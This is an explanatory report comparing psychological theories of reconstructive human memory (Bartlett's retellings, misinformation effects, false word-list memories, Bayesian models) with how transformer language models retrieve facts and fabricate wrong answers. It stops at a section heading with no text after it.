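# Reconstructive memory theory and how language models recall and distort facts

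## What is being compared with what?

Reconstructive memory theory is the view in psychology that people remember the past by rebuilding it from partial traces of what happened and general knowledge of how such things usually go, rather than by replaying stored records. This rebuilding produces characteristic errors. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer factual questions without looking anything up, and some of their wrong answers closely resemble human memory errors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists comparing memory in living organisms with memory in artificial agents among the newest lines of memory research.

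Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report wrong answers of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author. The real dissertation, from 2001, is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT, running GPT-4o without web search, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. It had the university and the field right, was one year off, and gave a title that shares several words with the real one. The other two chatbots were further off, naming Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007, but their titles were also believable.

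The human case is a memory of the psychologist Ulric Neisser, whose account is quoted in Scientific American's *Remember Pearl Harbor?* (2016). For many years Neisser had a clear memory of hearing about the attack of December 1941. In his memory, he was sitting in the living room listening to a baseball game on the radio when an announcement interrupted it, and he rushed upstairs to tell his mother. He realized only much later that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. In 1986, the psychologists Charles Thompson and Thaddeus Cowan proposed that he had been listening to a football game between two teams that shared their names with famous baseball teams. Neisser answered that a baseball fan like him would not make that mistake lightly. He thought his memory had replaced a dull activity with one that suited his image of himself and the meaning of the day.

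Both answers are mostly right but get a detail wrong, and the wrong detail is of a kind that usually belongs in that place. Neither answer came with any sign of doubt. The theory that psychologists built for errors like Neisser's could also explain errors like GPT-4o's, or the two could look alike for unrelated reasons. One reason for caution is that Neisser lived through that afternoon, whereas GPT-4o had only processed text.

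Most researchers call the model's error a hallucination, although Kalai and colleagues, who use the word, note that it differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. Others call it "confabulation", a disputed term borrowed from neurology. This report uses *fabrication* to mean a specific false or unsupported answer given as fact. Newer models still fabricate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test that asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", which are both wrong but fit the letters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund whose initials don't match.

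### Replaying a record and rebuilding one

The older view compared memory to storage. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory in 1885 by measuring how long it took to learn series of nonsense syllables, described experiences as "inscribed" in the mind, leaving traces to be read later. Thirty years later, the psychologist G. F. Stout still held that reviving the past means reinstating its objects, as far as possible, in their original order and manner. *Reconstructing Memory* quotes this view in order to reject it. If remembering worked that way, its errors would mostly be losses, just as a worn recording of a football broadcast has gaps and static but doesn't acquire scenes from a baseball game.

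Psychologists have doubted the storage picture since Frederic Bartlett's experiments of 1932. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) gives a detailed modern alternative, in which an experience leaves a pattern of features, including sights and sounds, how the person interpreted them, and what the person did. These features are spread across the brain, and no single location holds a complete record. A *trace* is what memory stores about one event or fact. In this account, it consists of the links that bind the features together.

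Remembering then begins with a cue, such as a question about Pearl Harbor, that reactivates some of the features. Activation spreads from these to the rest, a process that Schacter and colleagues call pattern completion. Since a cue can match several stored events, the person often has to narrow the search first. Once something comes to mind, the person must decide whether it is a memory rather than a fantasy or a general image, and whether it belongs to the event in question. Errors can occur at any of these steps. If two events overlap heavily, for example, a person may recall only what the events share. Thompson and Cowan explain the baseball game memory as this kind of error, since two pairs of teams had the same names.

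*Gist* is the general meaning of an experience or text, as opposed to its exact wording or detail, and people often remember it after they have forgotten the detail. A *schema* is organised general knowledge of what a kind of thing is usually like, such as what an American boy listens to on the radio. People use schemas to fill the gaps left by a weak memory trace. *Source monitoring* means judging where remembered information came from. It fails when someone retrieves a fragment of an event but cannot tell how or when they acquired it. *Reality monitoring* is a form of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or produced.

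*Reconstructive recall* here means rebuilding an event or fact from partial stored information and general knowledge, whether the result is right or wrong. Memory that works this way can still be mostly accurate. Schacter and colleagues set out to describe how, and they are interested in its errors because these reveal the process.

Psychologists also distinguish *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events a person experienced, from *semantic memory*, the memory of general facts without the occasion of learning them. Episodic memory brings a sense of reliving one's own past. Semantic memory includes knowing that Descartes died in Sweden, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neisser's error was an error of episodic memory, whereas a person answering a question about a dissertation title would normally draw on semantic memory. Schacter and colleagues, like much of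 the field, developed their account for episodic memory, so applying it to how language models recall facts already extends it beyond its original subject.

### How a transformer produces the next token

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

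P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Today's best-known language models are *transformers*, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer's *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. The weights stay fixed after training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens between input and output, which can be illustrated with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". A simple fact consists of a *subject* (Colosseum), a *relation* (located in) and an *object* (Italy), and the prompt leaves out the object.

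The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector only by adding to it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component do the adding. One kind, the *attention head*, moves information between positions. At the final "of", a head scores how well each position up to and including that one matches what the head responds to, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds a blend of the positions' vectors in those proportions. This can carry information about "Colosseum" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the answer.

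An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron; Ferrando and colleagues call it a feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the vector. Some researchers liken this to a memory lookup, since the first matrix detects patterns and the second determines what to add for each pattern detected. The vector that leaves a layer is x + A + M, where x is the vector that entered it, A is the sum of what the heads add and M is the MLP layer's output.

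After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score, its *logit*. Because that vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every head and MLP layer, the logit for "Italy" is also a sum, with one term for each of them. Researchers can therefore measure how much each component directly contributed to the logit for "Italy", which lets them study how facts are retrieved inside the model.

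A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose, with invented numbers and a three-token vocabulary, that Italy has a logit of 5, France 3 and Spain 1. Their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Softmax divides all the probability among the tokens, so the model always produces one. *Abstention*, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge, is possible only if the words that express it have high enough logits relative to the alternatives.

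The software can then pick the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to its probability. Random drawing lets the same weights give different answers to the same question. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if it was known, three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the true date is in autumn. A database with a wrong entry would have returned the same wrong date each time.

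### Two places where a model holds information

Most confusion about the comparison with human memory comes from mixing up two things that people call a model's memory. *Parametric memory* is information stored in the trained weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes it as a lossy and biased compression of the training data. The *context window* is the text a model can read directly while it produces an answer: the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents or search results the software has inserted, and the answer up to that point. Products may also keep user profiles, logs and databases outside the model, but these affect an answer only when software copies something from them into the context window.

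The three chatbots produced the dissertation title from their weights, since none of them searched the web. If someone had pasted Kalai's curriculum vitae into the prompt, GPT-4o could have copied the title, and a correct answer would not have been evidence of what its weights contain. In one test that Lin cites, adding retrieved text to GPT-4's prompt raised its factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0% without any change to its weights.

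Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* and Lin both describe the context window as a kind of working memory. The label fits in that the contents are temporary, but it can mislead, because human working memory lasts for seconds and holds very little, while a context window can hold the exact wording of a whole book. In some ways it is more like an open book on the desk. Psychologists test what people have retained by showing them a list of words, removing it and testing them later. If a researcher puts the same list in a prompt and asks about it a few lines further down, the model still has the exact words available. An error there would be striking, but it would be a different kind of failure from GPT-4o's wrong title.

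The two stores do interact. The weights determine how a model processes what is in the context window, and each token the model produces is added to the context for the next. GPT-4o's reply gave the year and the university before the title, so the wrong year was already in the context when the model produced the title. Even so, the claim that models "remember like people" has no clear meaning unless the writer specifies which store is meant.

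### What a useful analogy has to predict

Almost any two systems that make mistakes will make some of the same ones. For the comparison to be more than a metaphor, reconstructive memory theory has to predict which errors language models make, when they make them, and what happens inside the models as they do.

If models fill gaps as people do, a wrong answer should be typical of its kind, as baseball is of American radio and "boosting" is of dissertations on machine learning. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they may simply inherit human mistakes. There has never been a seahorse emoji, yet many people are convinced that one exists, and GPT-5 and Claude answer as if one does. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests that the models may have picked up the belief from people in the training data, or that people and models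 may both have inferred it from the many other sea creatures that do have an emoji. Only the second explanation would support the analogy.

Reconstruction should go wrong most often where the memory trace is weak, so models should make the most errors on facts that appeared rarely in training. But a purely statistical argument leads to the same prediction without any theory of memory. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should fabricate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Finding more fabrication about rare facts therefore cannot show which account is correct.

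Publications fit the statistical rule less well. Their titles tend to recur on personal web pages, in reference lists and in library catalogues, so few of them should be facts that appear only once, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way models represent such facts may be at fault, and say that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. This leaves open what the unreliable representation consists of, which a theory of partial traces might help explain.

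To find out, researchers have to look inside the model. If the analogy holds there, they should find that incomplete information about the particular item combines with general information about items of its type, and that the general information prevails when the particular information is weak. Other arrangements could also have produced GPT-4o's answer. The weights might hold nothing about Kalai's dissertation beyond his field and university, or they might hold the full title in a form that this question failed to bring out.

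## How do people rebuild memories, and which errors should follow?

Psychologists learn which errors reconstructive recall produces by choosing what participants see, hear or read, and later comparing it with what the participants report. The errors are regular enough to serve as predictions for other systems, including language models.

### Bartlett's retellings

In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett had British participants read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. A young man joins a war party and comes to think its members are ghosts. They tell him he is wounded, but he does not feel sick. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise, something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

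Bartlett used two procedures. In *repeated reproduction*, twenty people each wrote the story down from memory about 15 minutes after reading it, and again after longer gaps, sometimes of years. In *serial reproduction*, each person's version became the text for the next, as in the game of telephone. In both procedures, the story became shorter and more familiar. Canoes turned into boats and seal hunting into fishing. The ghosts lost their importance or disappeared, and the black thing sometimes became foam at the mouth. Bartlett concluded that people keep an overall impression and a few striking details, then use these to build a story that makes sense to them.

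Bartlett printed sample retellings but did not count the errors, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his repeated reproduction results. In 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson found that people made far fewer of these errors when the instructions stressed accuracy. Some of Bartlett's participants may therefore have been knowingly filling gaps in a half-forgotten story rather than misremembering it.

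Bergman and Roediger (1999) finally replicated Bartlett's findings in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* Their participants read the same tale and recalled it after 15 minutes and after a week. After six months, the researchers tested as many of them as they could find. People recalled less as time passed, and a growing proportion of what they did recall was distorted. At long delays they also added statements that had no counterpart in the tale. The storage view easily explains only the decline in how much people recalled.

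*Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out, however, that Bartlett gave several examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall and tried to explain them with the same schema theory.

### Books, broken glass and sleep

Later experimenters designed situations in which they could predict the error. In 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens had each participant wait for about 35 seconds in what looked like a graduate student's office, then took them to another room and asked what the office had contained. The office had a typewriter, which was normal at the time, and a skull, which was not. According to Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, 90% of participants recalled the typewriter, 50% recalled the skull, and 30% recalled books, though the office had none.

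Brewer and Treyens warned that the schema could also have supplied some of the correct answers. A participant who never noticed the typewriter could still list it and be right. Researchers can tell whether an answer came from memory or from the schema only where the office differed from a normal one, which is why the missing books are so informative, though they are not perfect evidence. When Steyvers and Hemmer asked people to name the objects in a photograph of the same office while looking at it, three of them named books. Some of the original participants may also have mistaken something in the office for books, which would be an error of perception rather than memory.

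Information that arrives after an event can change what people report about it. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted" each other. Nine students got each verb. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speed made much less difference. The students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two crashes at 40 mph.

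Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to find out whether the verb changed the memory or only nudged people who were guessing anyway. They showed 150 students a film with a four-second accident, then asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and the other 50 nothing about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none in the film. Sixteen people in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed. The "smashed" group had also given higher speed estimates, but this explained only part of the difference. Among people with similar estimates, those who had heard "smashed" were still about 12 percentage points more likely to report glass. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people had seen and what the question implied had merged into one memory.

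Others disagreed about what had happened to the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that misleading questions need not weaken it at all, and supported this with a modified test. Tversky and Tuchin responded with another version of the test in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony* (1989). In 1998, Schacter and colleagues reported that newer studies attributed most of the effect to confusion about sources, in which people remember the suggestion but not that it came from the question.

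False memories are easiest to produce with word lists. Psychologists call the method the DRM task, after James Deese, who devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995. Students hear a list of words such as *drowsy*, *bed*, *tired*, *pillow*, *rest* and *pajamas*, all associated with "sleep", which is not on the list. When Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the words they had heard, they included the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second, which used a larger set of lists. On recognition tests, where students judge whether a word was on a list, they accepted the missing word over 70% of the time in some conditions, nearly as often as words they had heard. They were just as confident about the missing word, and just as likely to say they specifically remembered hearing it rather than only finding it familiar.

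The effect grows with the number of associated words on the list and shrinks when each word comes with its own drawing, which gives people something distinctive to remember. Schacter and colleagues consider two explanations. The words may overlap so much in memory that people retain mainly what they have in common, or people may think of "sleep" while they listen and later mistake the thought for a word they heard. In *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, Miller and Wolford (1999) suggested that people may require less evidence before they accept a word that fits the theme. The error would then come from how people decide whether they heard the word, not from what they stored in memory.

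### Judging where a memory came from

Someone who reports the broken glass or the word "sleep" often has real information in mind but is wrong about where it came from. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay published their source monitoring framework in 1993 to explain how people judge the origins of memories. They proposed that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, because the memory has no label that gives its source. These qualities include how much sound and colour the memory has, and whether it contains a time and place or signs of mental effort. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the thinking that produced them. For example, a person who isn't sure whether they locked the door or only meant to can check whether they remember the feel of the key.

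Most of these judgments are quick and automatic. Slower ones draw on reasoning and general knowledge, as when Neisser realized that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. Both kinds can fail. A person who pictures broken glass to answer a question about it may later mistake the memory of that picture for part of the film. People may also accept a memory on weak evidence when they are not trying very hard.

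If so, a stricter test should reduce the errors, and sometimes it does. Schacter and colleagues describe an experiment by Chad Dodson and Marcia Johnson in which some students claimed to have seen a picture of an object they had only read about. They made this mistake less often when the test asked specifically about the source. But a stricter test helps only if the memory contains something that distinguishes the sources. In another study that Schacter and colleagues review, Mara Mather and her co-workers had different speakers read out DRM lists. When people falsely recognized a missing word, they were usually willing to name a speaker for it, and they picked the speaker of the related words more often than chance. When people had heard all the words on a theme together, asking them to examine their memories carefully for such details did not reduce the errors.

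### Gist, exact wording and cues

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory explains the same errors by what people store. In this theory, people form two traces of an experience at the same time. The *verbatim* trace holds the surface form, such as the words on the list. The *gist* trace holds the meaning, such as "words to do with sleep". A word from the list matches both traces, whereas "sleep", which was not on the list, matches only the gist. While the verbatim trace lasts, people can use it to reject a word that fits only the meaning. But verbatim traces fade faster, and people then rely mostly on the gist, which fits "sleep" at least as well as it fits "pillow".

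A gist comes from a particular list or story, while a schema comes from many earlier experiences. Someone who has forgotten the wording of "The War of the Ghosts" may still remember its gist and use a schema of fishing trips to fill in what the men were doing on the river.

The theory predicts that a delay should damage true memories more than false ones, and Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) review evidence that it does. As time passes, people recall fewer of the words on a DRM list, but their recall of the missing word tends to stay high or even rise. On delayed tests, they often recall the missing word more than the words they heard. Repeated testing has a similar effect. If people study a list once and then recall it several times, correct recall tends to stay stable while false recall tends to increase. Retrieving a correct memory can also strengthen it, which is why self-testing is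 a good way to study.

Recall also depends on the question. If remembering works by pattern completion, a cue should work better the more features it shares with the stored trace. In 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson stated this as a general principle called *encoding specificity*, which holds that a cue helps to the extent that it matches how the person originally took in the information. Without a matching cue, people can fail to recall things they have stored. In 1978, Richard Anderson and James Pichert had people read about a house from the point of view of either a burglar or a home buyer. After a first attempt at recall, people who switched to the other point of view produced details they had first left out. Those details must already have been in memory, which illustrates the difference between *encoding* (whether memory holds something at all) and *recall* (whether a person can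 produce it when asked).

### A formula for combining memory and expectation

Words like "gist" and "schema" leave open how strongly general knowledge should affect a particular memory. In 1991, Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Susan Duncan answered this with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining prior knowledge with new evidence. Much of their work concerned people's memory for the positions of dots in circles. The remembered value is a weighted average of the trace and the typical value for the category:

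estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × category mean

w = category variance / (category variance + trace variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. The category variance describes how much items of that kind differ, and the trace variance describes how unreliable the memory of this item is.

Suppose that apples are 8 cm wide on average, with an SD of 1 cm, and that a person's memory trace of one apple indicates 10 cm. If the trace also has an SD of 1 cm, then w = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 cm. If the trace is weaker, with an SD of 2 cm, its variance is 4, so w = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 cm. The weaker trace therefore produces an estimate closer to the average apple.

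This bias makes memory more accurate overall. A person who relied only on a trace with an SD of 2 would typically be wrong by about 2 cm. Using the formula reduces the typical error over many apples to about 0.9 cm. However, the bias can make memory less accurate for unusual items. For an apple that really is 10 cm wide, a person with a fairly good trace (an SD of 1) would have a typical error of 1.1 cm using the formula and 1.0 cm ignoring the average.

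*A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory* (Hemmer and Steyvers, 2009) uses an equivalent formula but applies w to the category mean, so a high w there means a strong pull towards the average. In this version, a person can also draw several noisy samples from memory, which gives the trace more weight. The average of four independent samples with an SD of 2 has an SD of 1, which brings the estimate back to 9 cm.

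Researchers tested the theory with pictures of fruits, vegetables and meaningless blue shapes. First, 18 students judged the smallest, average and largest size for each fruit and vegetable. Another 25 students then saw pictures for two seconds each and later adjusted an image on the screen to the size they remembered. In all three categories, these students remembered small items as larger than they were and large items as smaller.

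The fruits and vegetables had a second effect. A small apple and a large strawberry can take up the same space on a screen. Both are small for a fruit, which should make people remember them as larger than they were. But the strawberry is large for a strawberry, which should make people remember it as smaller. Consistent with this, people's memories of objects shown at the same size were biased differently depending on whether the object was large or small for its kind. The blue shapes showed no such effect, since people didn't know how large each one should be. Hemmer and Steyvers conclude that people use knowledge about the specific object if they have it and otherwise rely on the broader category. Someone who has never heard of a chayote, a kind of gourd, can still remember it as roughly the size of a vegetable. The typical error therefore depends on what the person knows.

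Most facts, unlike sizes, cannot be averaged, since no answer lies halfway between Harvard and MIT. Bayes' rule still applies, but the result is a choice between candidates. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, give an example from hearing. Someone says "I bought a pear at the farmers' market", but the sound is closer to "bear". Suppose that the sound fits "bear" fully (1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8), while the listener's prior expectations are 0.1 for "bear" and 0.9 for "pear". Multiplying gives 0.1 for "bear" and 0.72 for "pear". Dividing each by the total of 0.82 gives probabilities of 12% and 88%, so the listener hears "pear" even though the sound fits "bear" better. In the same way, someone with a weak memory of an unusual fact could recall a common answer instead. *A Bayesian Account of Memory for Text*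 applies the approach to reading. In its model, readers use background knowledge to infer the patterns in a text and then recall words typical of those patterns. The model makes precise predictions about which words they will remember, correctly or not.

### Why retellings drift

The formula also explains why Bartlett's chains moved towards the familiar. Suppose the person who remembers a 10 cm apple as 9 cm draws it at that size for a second person, whose trace is equally uncertain. On average, the second person will remember it as 8.5 cm, the third as 8.25 and the fifth as about 8.06. Each retelling multiplies the distance from the average size by w. With the weaker trace, where w is 0.2, the second person will remember the apple as 8.08 cm on average.

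In 2010, Jing Xu and Thomas Griffiths analysed such chains mathematically and showed that they end up reflecting the expectations of the people in them, which statisticians call the *prior*, whatever the starting point. Meylan and colleagues used this result in a large web-based game of telephone with spoken sentences to learn what English speakers expect other people to say. They note that a chain converges on the prior only after enough repetitions and under certain conditions. One condition is how people choose their answers. If each person picks a size at random, in proportion to how probable they think it is, the sizes late in the chain will vary as much as real apples do, with an SD of 1 cm. If everyone instead gives their single best estimate, the sizes will still centre on 8 cm but will cluster more tightly, with an SD of about 0.6 cm for the better trace.

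A person who repeatedly recalls something still has a trace of the original, so their account should drift less than one passed along a chain of people. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two procedures using DRM lists. Recall of the listed words stayed constant when the same person recalled them repeatedly, but declined markedly when the words passed from one person to another. A chain of retellings therefore reveals people's expectations well, but it exaggerates how quickly any one person's memory changes.

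### A neural network that misremembers

The Bayesian formula describes the result of combining trace and expectation, but not how a brain might combine them. Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess built a computer model of one possible process, which they summarize in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. One part of the model represents the hippocampus, a brain structure that records new experiences quickly. The other part represents the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which learns more slowly.

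The hippocampal part stores an experience and later replays it, as the brain appears to do during rest and sleep. The replayed experiences train the second part, a neural network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each experience into a small set of numbers, the *latent variables*, and its decoder rebuilds the experience from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Over time, the network learns what experiences of a given kind have in common. It can then complete an experience from a fragment or produce one that never happened. Spens and Burgess think this is why remembering and imagining involve similar brain circuits, and why damage to the hippocampal region can impair both.

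The trained network also changes what the hippocampus needs to store. The concept "beach" predicts sand, sea and much of the rest of the scene, so a memory of a day at the beach can consist of that concept plus the details the network failed to predict, such as an unfamiliar song or a particular sandcastle. This helps explain why people in Steyvers and Hemmer's study of ordinary scenes recalled both the most expected and the most surprising objects better than those in between. The network could supply the expected objects, while the hippocampus would store the surprising ones in detail.

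Such a trace may not include every detail of the object. Lew and Howe showed people objects in odd places, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. People remembered these objects better than ones in their usual places, but when they had to put an object back where they had seen it, they were more likely to move it to an expected place. A person can therefore remember a surprising object correctly but fill in one of its details from the schema.

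Because the model relies on concepts from the start, it makes errors even before the memory trace fades. In simulations of the DRM task, it falsely recalled the missing word, as people do. When it received a category label before an ambiguous image, its memory of the image shifted towards the label. Through replay, memories become part of general knowledge and lose their unique details, which makes them more distorted but also more useful for drawing new conclusions.

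These simulations show that a network trained to predict its input can produce human-like memory errors. Other designs might produce the same errors, so the simulations don't show that the brain works this way. But they make the comparison between human memory and language models more plausible, because language models also learn by prediction and compress what they learn.

### Are the errors a price worth paying?

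If general knowledge improves recall on average, then the false memories in these experiments may be a side effect of a system that usually works well. Steyvers and Hemmer argue that laboratory studies exaggerate how often such errors occur. Offices without books are rare, and Brewer and Treyens had to create one. When Steyvers and Hemmer tested memory for unaltered photographs of kitchens, offices and similar scenes, only 9% of people's answers about highly expected objects were wrong, compared with 18% for unexpected ones. They also asked people who had never seen the photographs to list the objects they would expect in each type of scene. The first object listed was in the photograph 85% of the time, and even after 16 guesses more than 55% were right. People still made errors when an expected object happened to be missing. For example, 19% recalled a tablecloth in a dining room that had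 none.

In *Graceful forgetting*, de Cheveigné (2026) compares memory to a diary with a limit of 1,000 words, which the writer can keep up to date only by rewriting it every day in ever more condensed form. He gives three reasons for condensing: storage is limited, a large store takes longer to search, and old details tend to matter less as new ones arrive. He concedes that the first reason is hard to prove, because estimates of the brain's capacity vary enormously, and he does not rule out that the brain could hold everything.

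Efficiency explains the errors about the books and the tablecloth well, since assuming such things are present is usually right. It explains the broken glass less well, because that mistake came from a misleading word in a question. Believing what other people say about an event is often sensible, but losing track of who said it is harder to describe as a benefit.

### Seven predictions

Together, these experiments and theories predict how a system that recalls facts by reconstruction should behave.

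1. Typical values fill gaps. When a detail is missing, the answer should be one that is common for that kind of item, as books are in offices. Wrong answers that are no more typical than chance would count against reconstruction.

2. This pull grows as the trace weakens. Errors about poorly learned facts should be closer to the typical answer, as well as more frequent. Frequency alone would not be enough, since the statistical argument of Kalai and colleagues predicts that too.

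3. Related but absent items are acceptable to the system as remembered ones. It should take "sleep" for a word on the list far more often than an unrelated word, and more often still as the number of related words grows.

4. Sources are easy to confuse. The system should sometimes give correct information and attribute it to the wrong place, or treat something it produced itself as something it learned. Asking about the source should help when the stored information distinguishes the possible sources.

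5. Cues that resemble the learning situation help recall. A question worded like the original material should bring out facts that a different wording misses, which would show that the system had stored them.

6. Confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy. It may be useful overall, but it should fail especially for wrong answers that fit the gist, since DRM participants are as sure of these as of correct ones.

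7. Recalling can change what is stored. Answering a question once should affect later answers to it, by strengthening a correct memory or by making an error more likely to return.

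## How does a language model retrieve a fact?

If language models rebuild facts from a trace and general knowledge, researchers should be able to find both inside the network and see where it combines them. They have looked for both using short prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

The vector at the last position, "of", starts out representing a common preposition, and by the last layer it has to give "Italy" a high logit. Attention heads have to move information there from the earlier words, and the weights of some component along the way have to supply the connection between the Colosseum and Italy.

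*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed a three-step account that much later work builds on. First, as the model processes "Colosseum", early MLP layers add information about the building to that position. Attention heads then bring information about the relation, "in the country of", to the last position. Finally, heads at the last position extract "Italy" from the information built up at "Colosseum".

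### Corrupting a prompt and repairing it

A vector can contain information that the model never uses, so researchers test each step by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one influential test, called *causal tracing*.

On the Colosseum prompt, causal tracing would take three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors for "Colosseum", which blurs the subject and lowers the probability of "Italy". In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and one layer, and let the model continue from there. The more the answer recovers, the more that vector matters:

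indirect effect = P(Italy | noise, one vector restored) − P(Italy | noise)

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Models often split a name into several tokens, and the last of these is the first position that can draw on the whole name.

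Meng and colleagues also restored the output of single components at that position. Restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6, but attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

Causal tracing is one form of *activation patching*, which means copying a vector from one run of the model into another. The two runs can use different prompts. If a researcher copies the vector for "Eiffel Tower" into the Colosseum prompt and the answer changes to "France", that vector carried the information that determined the answer. A *knockout* instead removes something, such as a component's output or a head's access to certain words.

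### Three steps to "Italy"

To find out what a model adds to a name, Geva and colleagues took the vector at the name's last token partway through the network and multiplied it by the matrix that normally produces the logits. This gives a rough list of the words most strongly associated with the vector. In GPT-2 XL, the list for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off early MLP layers at the name's last token reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

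Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the words "in the country of" cannot affect the vector for "Colosseum" that precedes them. The model therefore collects many kinds of information about the building, though the question needs only one item. (Some models also form internal signals that mark a name as familiar, which affect whether they answer at all.) Some of the information is only loosely related to the subject. The words read from the vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This way of reading vectors is imprecise, especially in early layers, but the mixture looks more like a gist of the subject than a record of facts about it.

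Geva and colleagues used knockouts to find out when information reaches the last position, blocking that position from attending to certain words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject's name, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. Blocking the subject's name lowered it by up to 60% in later layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject.

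For the final step, they translated the output of each attention layer at the last position into words. In 68.2% of prompts, the top word from at least one layer was the model's final answer. This fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject. The final answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads did more than copy the most prominent word from it. MLP layers at the last position also produced the answer, but in only 31.3% of prompts.

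Some attention heads also seem to store facts. The researchers found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer in 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39% of such cases in the larger GPT-J. This complicates the view of Meng and colleagues that MLP layers hold the facts and attention only moves them.

### What studies of newer models changed

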